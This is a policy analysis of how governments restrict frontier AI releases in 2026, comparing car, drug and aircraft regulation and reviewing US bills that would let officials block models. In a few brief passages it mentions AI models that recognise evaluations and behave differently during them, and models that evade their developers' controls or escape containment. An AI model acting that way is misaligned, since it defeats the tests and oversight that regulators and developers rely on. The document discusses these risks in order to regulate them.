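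The storage rules are sensible, since a government copy of an unreleased model is one more copy that a spy could steal. Sharing the review among agencies makes it harder for one hostile official to hold up a launch, but it also means no single person can tell a developer that the review is over.

The secrecy extended beyond the framework to the benchmark, which the June order had already classified. Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A company outside the group therefore couldn't find out where the threshold lay, how the review worked or how earlier models had done. One critic quoted by Forlini objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the most important technology in the world.

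Governments have a fair reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train its model to look harmless on a published set of hacking tasks. That reason doesn't apply to the review procedure, since knowing how many days officials have to decide wouldn't make anyone better at hacking.

In October President Trump added another layer, an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December. Auditors could bring skills that the government is short of, and some independence from both the companies and the White House. But auditors check conduct against a standard, and if that standard stays classified, the public will learn that a company passed but not what the standard required.

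### Britain tests without the threat

AISI began its voluntary testing in 2023 and has since examined many of the leading models. It reviewed Fable's safeguards before Fable launched. AISI can tell a company that a safeguard is weak, and the company then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead anyway.

On paper this is close to what the June order offered American developers, but Britain lacks the leverage that the Commerce Department gives the American government. British ministers also have export controls, but those are of little use against a model that runs on American servers and reaches Britain as an online service. A developer that ignored AISI's advice would risk some embarrassment and the loss of future goodwill.

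The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In December 2026 ministers rejected a legal duty to submit models for testing.

There is a decent case for that choice. Developers value AISI for its skill, and engineers who regard it as a helpful second opinion will show it more than a statute could easily specify. Britain is also a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a company that found a British duty too much trouble could believably threaten to launch everywhere else first. That would leave British users with older models and AISI with nothing to test until after the release.

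But access that depends on goodwill can end for reasons that have nothing to do with Britain. In August 2026 it was already unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework, and in September the US government asked for models to be withheld from British testers. A developer that tests with AISI only voluntarily has no legal reason to refuse such a request, and after June it had an obvious reason to agree.

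A British duty would at least give the company a legal obligation to cite. It might also trap the company between two governments, and the most likely result would then be a late British launch. But the duty could be narrow. The company would notify AISI of a coming release, give it access for a fixed number of days, and then release as planned whatever AISI concluded. This would change very little for developers that already cooperate, which weakens the concern that it would sour relations with them. It would mainly affect a company that decided to stop cooperating.

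### Why a voluntary review came to bind

In July, an American developer with a finished model had good reason to accept a restricted launch, even without a statute requiring it. OpenAI had accepted one and had its model on general sale in 13 days. Anthropic had launched first and lost both its models for 18 days, along with an unknown number of customers and several weeks of its executives' time.

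Cooperating with the government has offered developers less protection than this comparison suggests. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch, and government testers had attacked the safeguards. None of this counted as clearance, because the June order doesn't provide for any. The White House insisted that no permission is "required or granted", which means that developers also cannot obtain permission to rely on later. A drug company that wins approval can plan around it and go to court if the regulator withdraws it without good reason, whereas a developer that passes a voluntary review could still receive another letter within days.

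Without published criteria, nobody could check each decision. Anthropic said that its model did nothing others couldn't, and the government said that it had made its own assessment. Both statements might be true if the government was measuring something else. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started to draft a scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The rating depends on how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people could find out about it. Companies that write their own scale have an interest in making it lenient. Even so, if officials had been using a public scale like this in June, they would have had to say how much the weakness added to what existing tools could do, and the argument over Fable would have been about evidence.

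There was also no deadline for a decision. The June order sets a 30-day limit on how long the government has access to the model before the partners get it, but it doesn't require anyone to decide anything in that time and has no provision for what happens afterward.

Without criteria, nobody can now settle whether the government also treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI because of their existing dispute. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, after the Pentagon had labelled it a national security risk and the president had told agencies to stop using its models. The harsher treatment may have been because Fable was already public when officials became alarmed, whereas GPT-5.6 wasn't, which would be a good reason. But the government explained itself only in private letters, so it can't expect outsiders to assume that this was the reason.

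### The case for speed and discretion

The officials have a stronger case than their critics usually allow. If a model really could help a hostile intelligence service break into power stations, the damage might be done within days. An is-informed letter took effect the evening it was issued, whereas an agency that had to propose a rule, invite comments and publish a final version would finish after the model was obsolete. An injunction is quicker than a rule, but to get one the government might have to reveal in court how it knew that somebody was after the model.

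Discretion also let officials reverse course quickly. Two weeks after the order, they had restored access to Mythos for the people defending critical infrastructure, and four days later they dropped the controls. Formal rules are rarely so easy to undo. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mayer Brown has doubts about the legal theory, but observes that the department used the tools it had and could still replace them with more tailored controls. For example, it suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary entry on the export-control list that applied to every developer.

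A fixed threshold might have been worse for developers. If any model above a certain hacking score had been required to wait 30 days, GPT-5.6 would have reached the public more than two weeks later than it did.

All of this supports letting officials act first, but not leaving out a review afterwards. Once the model is off, speed is no longer needed, and a judge with a security clearance can look at secret evidence without publishing it, as American judges already do in surveillance cases. The company could at least see a summary of the case against its product. An order that lapsed after two or three weeks unless a judge extended it would have worked just as fast on the evening of 12 June. The department would also have had to prepare an explanation by early July, and might have thought harder about whether it had one before sending the letter.

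The strongest reason for officials to want this is that their present method depends on nobody challenging the threat behind the voluntary review. If a court rules that using a model over the internet isn't an export, that threat immediately becomes much weaker, and developers will notice. The method also works best on hosted models, which have the least need for an emergency power to stop them.

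## How cars, medicines and aircraft reach the market

An American carmaker needs a government certificate for a new car's emissions, but, like an AI developer, it can sell its product without anyone approving its safety first. A drug company or an aircraft manufacturer has to wait until a regulator accepts that its product is safe enough. The United States has run all three systems for decades, so their successes and failures are fairly well known.

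### Cars: binding safety rules without prior approval

Congress created the system for cars in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards. The U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards* requires each one to be practicable, meet a need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The brake standard, for example, requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. The maker decides how to test its car, declares that the car complies and starts selling it.

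NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, according to its *OVSC Mission*. Instead, independent laboratories have tested a selection of new vehicles for the agency each year since 1968. NHTSA buys the vehicles from dealers so that manufacturers can't submit specially prepared ones. If a vehicle fails, its manufacturer can examine it and question the laboratory's staff. The agency may then open an investigation and tell the manufacturer that a recall looks necessary.

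A carmaker that disputes an alleged defect gets a public hearing. If it loses, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code provides that the Secretary of Transportation "shall order" it to notify owners and fix the defect. Dealers may not sell new cars covered by a recall until they are repaired, and fines for a related series of violations can exceed $100 million.

Vehicle makers must also report safety defects they discover, and they start most recalls. NHTSA (2026) counted 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. The agency influenced only 102 of those recalls, but they covered just over half the vehicles.

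Most recalls in 2025, 649 of 891, dealt with defects rather than breaches of the objective standards. The law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, nearly the same words that New York removed from its AI law after the governor complained of vagueness. Carmakers have operated under that definition for sixty years, while regulators and judges have worked out its meaning case by case. In a 1975 dispute over General Motors wheels, for example, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use could amount to a defect.

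The system also depends on finding the product. Makers can write to owners because states register cars, but NHTSA put the average completion rate for 2024 vehicle recalls at only 73.4%. The rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment were lower, mainly because their ownership records are worse. The largest recall ever covered more than 63 million Takata airbags. Canis notes in *Motor Vehicle Safety* that NHTSA's handling of it was one reason the agency's performance became controversial.

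Software makes the standards harder to apply. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. AI models that recognize evaluations pose a similar problem. New designs can also be incompatible with existing tests. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA said that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency's test procedures will work on it.

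### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has shown how quickly a company can recall software. On three days in April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Waymo did not have to track down individual owners because it owns the whole fleet.

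Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The next day a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. For now it is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent fix.

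Waymo filed a second recall the same day, about cars that failed to follow hand signals from police. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company had finished the update to fix this on 6 November, about two weeks before filing. Regulators should be cautious about such fixes, because one from an earlier recall may not have worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every affected car already had new software to stop it from passing school buses when Waymo filed that recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations had happened after it.

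A mechanic who replaces a faulty airbag can be fairly sure that the new one works, but a company that changes driving software has to find out whether the change also works in situations its engineers didn't think of. AI developers face the same difficulty when they patch a safeguard, so a law that let officials recall a model would also need to include a way to test the repair.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents led to a ban and a recall, although none caused a collision or an injury. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but recall law doesn't let a manufacturer use a good average to excuse a dangerous defect. California's SB 53 lets AI developers keep most near misses comparable to the closed-lane incidents to themselves.

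Waymo was only partly free to release its cars, however, because driverless cars need permits to operate in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which ordered the cars off the state's freeways, issues those permits. The state could therefore suspend a permission it had given, whereas the federal government relied on recall.

### How a medicine gets approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug at several stages. After testing the drug in the laboratory and on animals, the company applies to the FDA to test it on people. The trial can start 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold, so the company doesn't need the agency's explicit approval at this stage.

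Trials usually come in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands, usually by randomly assigning some to the drug and the rest to a placebo or an existing treatment. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

The company then applies to sell the drug and must wait for an answer. The FDA normally aims to review an application in ten months, or six for a drug that could be a significant improvement. It weighs the benefits against the risks for a particular group of patients, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand further studies, stronger warnings or, as a last resort, the drug's withdrawal.

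Selling a drug used to require much less. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies elsewhere. A less strict or busier reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

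### Approving too much and approving too late

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or refusing a good one. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that the 1962 law had led the FDA to delay or refuse far too many good drugs. More than 40 new drugs a year had reached the market before the law, and about 16 a year did afterwards. He estimated that patients lost much more from going without new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

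Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but they also fell about threefold in Britain, so regulation can't explain the whole decline. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective, which casts doubt on Peltzman's belief that the market already punished sellers of useless drugs.

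Later reforms aimed to speed up the FDA's reviews. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1% to 5.3%, though so few drugs were involved that chance could explain the rise.

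Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. If an AI review has no deadline, developers don't know how long it will take, as was the case in the summer of 2026. But a tight deadline could push an understaffed agency to approve models it hasn't finished examining.

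The best-known harmful drug of this period is the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 after a six-month review. In a trial published the next year, Vioxx users had more heart attacks than people taking an older painkiller, but the label carried no clear warning until 2002. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after another trial, in which users had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

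Doctors were unlikely to notice this because heart attacks are already common among older patients. Only controlled trials revealed the excess. Some harms from AI would be equally hard to spot. If a model made ordinary fraud or hacking 20% more common, no individual victim could tell that the model was the cause, and monitoring that relies on complaints would probably miss the increase.

Even so, faster review may have done more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the user-fee reforms saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. It put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at 56,000 years at most, though that figure depends heavily on how many deaths are attributed to Vioxx.

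The right balance also varies with the disease. The usual limit on the risk of approving a useless drug is 2.5%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do patients the most good overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, they found that about 25% would be better, while for less deadly diseases the usual limit was slightly too lax. The same reasoning suggests that an AI regulator should demand more evidence for publishing a model's weights than for letting a hospital try the model under supervision.

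### Aircraft and the manufacturers who help certify them

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show this, because by the 3/n rule they would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure.

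Engineers calculate how often an aircraft will be lost from how often its parts fail. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the aircraft is lost only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. The method depends on knowing how often the parts fail, on the failures being independent, and on engineers correctly predicting what each failure will do.

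The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check all this itself. Good Morning America explained that the agency delegates some certification work to manufacturers such as Boeing under a programme set up by Congress. A company's own employees approve parts of its design on the government's behalf. Critics call this a conflict of interest, but the employees know the aircraft better than anyone else. From 2009 to 2025, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, which suggests that delegation can work.

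Aircraft certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. Five months later, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that crash killed 157 people.

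Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation and correct it within seconds. Its engineers therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, so the strictest requirements for backup didn't apply. Even a flawless calculation could produce the wrong rating, because it relied on a mistaken judgement about how pilots would react.

The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, as well as the FAA's weak oversight, which it attributed to regulatory capture. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quoted its finding that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing". Democratic staff wrote the report. An earlier panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical and supported delegation in principle. Congress kept delegation but tightened the FAA's control over the employees who do the delegated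 work.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an update, amending a certificate that dated back to the first 737 in 1967, although new software changed how the aircraft behaved. AI developers often build a new model on an old one, so a regulator that gave updates a lighter review would have to watch for similar changes in behavior.

Certification didn't make later action quicker, and officials who have certified a product have to admit a mistake to withdraw it. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time most other countries had already acted.

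### Four differences from frontier models

| | Cars | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures of safety | Good for brakes and seat belts, weak for driving software | Controlled trials for a stated disease | Failure rates calculated from the parts | Few, and disputed |
| Speed of change | Years, but weeks for software | The approved drug stays the same | Designs last for decades | Months, with updates in between |
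| Worst harm | Few deaths per crash, but millions of cars can share a defect | Tens of thousands of patients | Hundreds of deaths per crash | No agreed upper limit |
| Recall | About three-quarters of vehicles | Sales stop, but nobody can undo past doses | Officials can ground a fleet within hours | Immediate for a hosted model, impossible for published weights |

AI lags furthest behind these industries in having agreed measures of safety. A drug trial estimates an average effect on patients, who are not trying to make the drug fail, whereas AI safeguards have to hold against the most persistent attacker. Aircraft engineers can calculate risk from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody can yet break an AI model into parts and calculate the chance that it will help with an attack.

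A ten-month review is tolerable for a medicine that doctors may prescribe for decades, but it would take longer than most AI models stay in use. Aircraft certification takes even longer.

Cars show that a government can let makers release products without prior approval if the first harm is usually small and the maker can fix the product afterwards. A developer can fix a hosted model more easily than a carmaker can fix a car, but it can't fix the copies people have downloaded once it publishes a model's weights. If a model might help someone cause a disaster, the first harm could be large, so the argument for prior approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish such a model's weights.

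### Whether AI should have an FDA

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017), which predates today's chatbots, proposed a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a similar case for today's large models. The Institute, a British research organization, wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and pass approval gates, with monitoring after release.

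*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out one of the more detailed plans. It would cover only the largest AI projects, which would need approval once before training and again before release. The paper recommends preparing before the government requires approval for frontier models. Some of that preparation is urgent, and other recommendations should be well under way by then.

In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the cost of building a capable model would keep falling, so bad actors would eventually build one without a licence, and that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. *Certified Safe* exempts smaller projects, which limits the damage to competition but doesn't solve the problem of cheaper models. A licence could still delay the most dangerous capabilities, because the most expensive projects usually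 reach them first, giving defenders time to prepare.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the government had the skills to license AI well. The 737 MAX case supports their concern, since the FAA depended on Boeing partly because Boeing had the engineers. An AI agency would probably depend on developers even more at first.

Carpenter and Ezell, whose *An FDA for AI?* took the comparison most seriously, came down somewhere in between. They warned that a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly, for several reasons:

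- A drug is a particular molecule, but it is hard to define the product when a model can gain new tools or further training after approval.
- Drug reviewers know roughly what kinds of harm to look for, whereas experts disagree about both the nature and the likelihood of the worst harms from AI.
- A drug mainly affects the person who takes it, but a model can harm people who have never used it.
- Several companies may share responsibility for an AI product, from the developer of the model to the business that builds a service on it.

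They did not rule out approval, but suggested that governments first learn from lighter rules and better tests, as the FDA had done. American drug law began with labelling rules in 1906, added safety review in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962.

Good drug trials were fairly rare before 1962 and became routine because companies couldn't sell a new drug without them. Supporters of approval can also argue from this history that governments shouldn't wait for good AI tests before requiring approval, because developers will invest in such tests only when a release depends on them. They are probably right about the incentive, but scientists already knew how to run a controlled trial when the 1962 law made companies do it. Nobody has yet worked out an equally convincing test of a frontier model.

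## American proposals to let the government block a release

The academic case for licensing frontier models dates from July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that a model can have dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse once the model is released, and that the abilities then spread to other people's models. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce both, which might mean licensing the most capable models. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they conceded that the industry might capture its regulator.

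The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it never passed.

The next proposal came in 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. The department is a reasonable choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and can test a model against secrets that few private testers may see. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day.

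A developer would face that penalty for skipping the tests but not for doing badly in them. The results would inform a plan for Congress, and the bill's text on congress.wiki requires that plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Testing before licensing is defensible, since nobody yet has a test good enough to support a licence. But the government could find out that a model is dangerous and then wait an unknown length of time for the power to stop it.

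### Four ways to stop a model

The main proposals of 2026 would close that gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan revised it in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

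Anthropic wrote the fourth proposal, a draft bill that it showed privately to members of Congress until Politico published it in October.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Licensed independent verification organizations | Evaluators who register with the department |
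| Reason for stopping a model | It has no approval | It fails federal standards or looks unacceptably dangerous | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who has to make the case | The developer, to get approval | The developer has to meet the standards | The Secretary, at a hearing after the order | The department, in court before any order |
| If officials do nothing | No release | Release, if the model meets the standards | Release | Release |
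| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Mostly overridden, though they survive in the November version | Mostly overridden |

### Approval before release

Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release any advanced model, with outside bodies doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves over social media and foreign interference, and failed both times. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions so far.

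A licensing law has to settle which updates to a model need another approval. The July FRONTIER Act raises a similar question because it requires a new report after a "substantial modification". It gives officials 180 days to write criteria for what counts as one. Under that bill, a company that wrongly decides an update doesn't qualify has failed to publish a required document. In a licensing law, the same criteria would determine whether a product could stay on sale, so companies would contest their wording closely.

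### Government staff inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the government would run the tests itself, officials wouldn't have to rely on results reported by others. But it would have to recruit evaluators from a very small field and pay them government salaries.

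Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let the government control development as well as release. CAISI, the department's testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or what goes into building them, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as enough to ban fully automated AI research. A developer under such a limit might have no new model to submit, even if officials would have approved its release.

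One of the sponsors, Rep. Maloy of Utah, is a Republican, while the other two bills currently have no Republican sponsors. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy argued that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

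The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, developers wouldn't have to meet its standards until about December 2028, and several generations of models would come out in between. Until then, SAFE would work much like a power to block releases without any standards developers could use to learn what to avoid.

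### Emergency orders that expire

The July FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could intervene. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process would usually begin with an evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one permanently and show it unredacted records at any time. If the evaluator decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

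The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. In every order, the Secretary would have to explain its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

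A developer that objected could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that it could go to the federal district court in Washington, and then to the appeals court there. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. Even so, 45 days is a long time for a provisional order. It is longer than the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 lasted combined, and the Secretary wouldn't need a full written finding until the 45 days ended.

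The summary also describes the procedure as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another surprise export-control letter if the department cited such a risk as its reason. If the department cited foreign spies instead, it could argue that it was acting on different grounds, and a judge would have to decide whether to believe it.

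The bill defines "imminent" loosely, so the Secretary's power depends on how a judge reads it. The US House of Representatives' text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a disaster as large as those in California's SB 53. Under a literal reading, the risk is present as soon as somebody could misuse the model, even if nobody expects an attack for years, which would give the Secretary very broad power. A judge might instead prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and look for signs of danger in the coming days or weeks, which would make the power very narrow.

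Trahan and Obernolte took more care over the evaluators. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a good enough fix that the developer then failed to make. A firm would therefore have a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It might report so many that officials miss the important ones, but that is better than hiding them. The developer would still choose which licensed firm to hire.

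*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the official who would license these firms, a new Under Secretary, would not need Senate confirmation, unlike every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would both appoint the person who oversees the evaluators and decide how to respond to the evaluators' warnings.

The Secretary would hear about some dangers in other ways. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident involve no actual harm. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, unlike under California's law. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving employees no channel for reporting violations. That seems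 a serious omission, because the bill depends on officials finding out in time.

Trahan's November revision keeps the outside evaluators and the power to block a release. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

### When officials run out of time

In June OpenAI published its own blueprint for regulation. According to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out evaluations. If the agency had enough staff for ten evaluations a year and developers released fifteen models,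 five would come out without a completed evaluation, and their developers would still have complied with the rule.

More money would help CAISI. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June, would give it $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But even a well-funded agency can fall behind if it has to match the salaries of the companies it tests.

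If a licensing scheme sets no deadline for decisions, an official who would rather not refuse a model openly can leave the application undecided, and the developer then has no decision to appeal. The missing deadline would also make the scheme easier to challenge under the First Amendment.

Lawmakers could choose a different default for each form of release. If the deadline passed without a decision, a developer could release a hosted model, because officials could still have it switched off later. The developer would have to wait for a decision before releasing downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them.

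Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model goes on sale unless the Secretary issues an order to stop it, and a stopped model comes back after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts again. The second default is better than the first, because officials who still think a model is about to cause a catastrophe after six weeks should be able to write down why.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only with a federal court's approval, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The department would have to prove to the court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

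Anthropic's draft bill would cover only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models evading their developers' controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped somebody make a nerve agent could fall under that bill but not Anthropic's.

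Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's provision for revoking a careless evaluator's licence. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

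Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, focused on the draft's instructions to the judge. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of not issuing one. This is more one-sided than ordinary American law, under which a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest.

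There is a decent argument for involving a judge. After the June letter to Anthropic, any company might want the next order to come from somebody who has to hear both sides. Courts can also act quickly, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so in an emergency. The requirement to go to court is much easier to defend than the instructions about what the court should weigh. Hashim also credits the draft with improvements on FRONTIER, including provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

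Overall, he thinks the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. He quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about rules the government might enforce against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that Anthropic, long seen as the lab that promotes safety, was now on the defensive.

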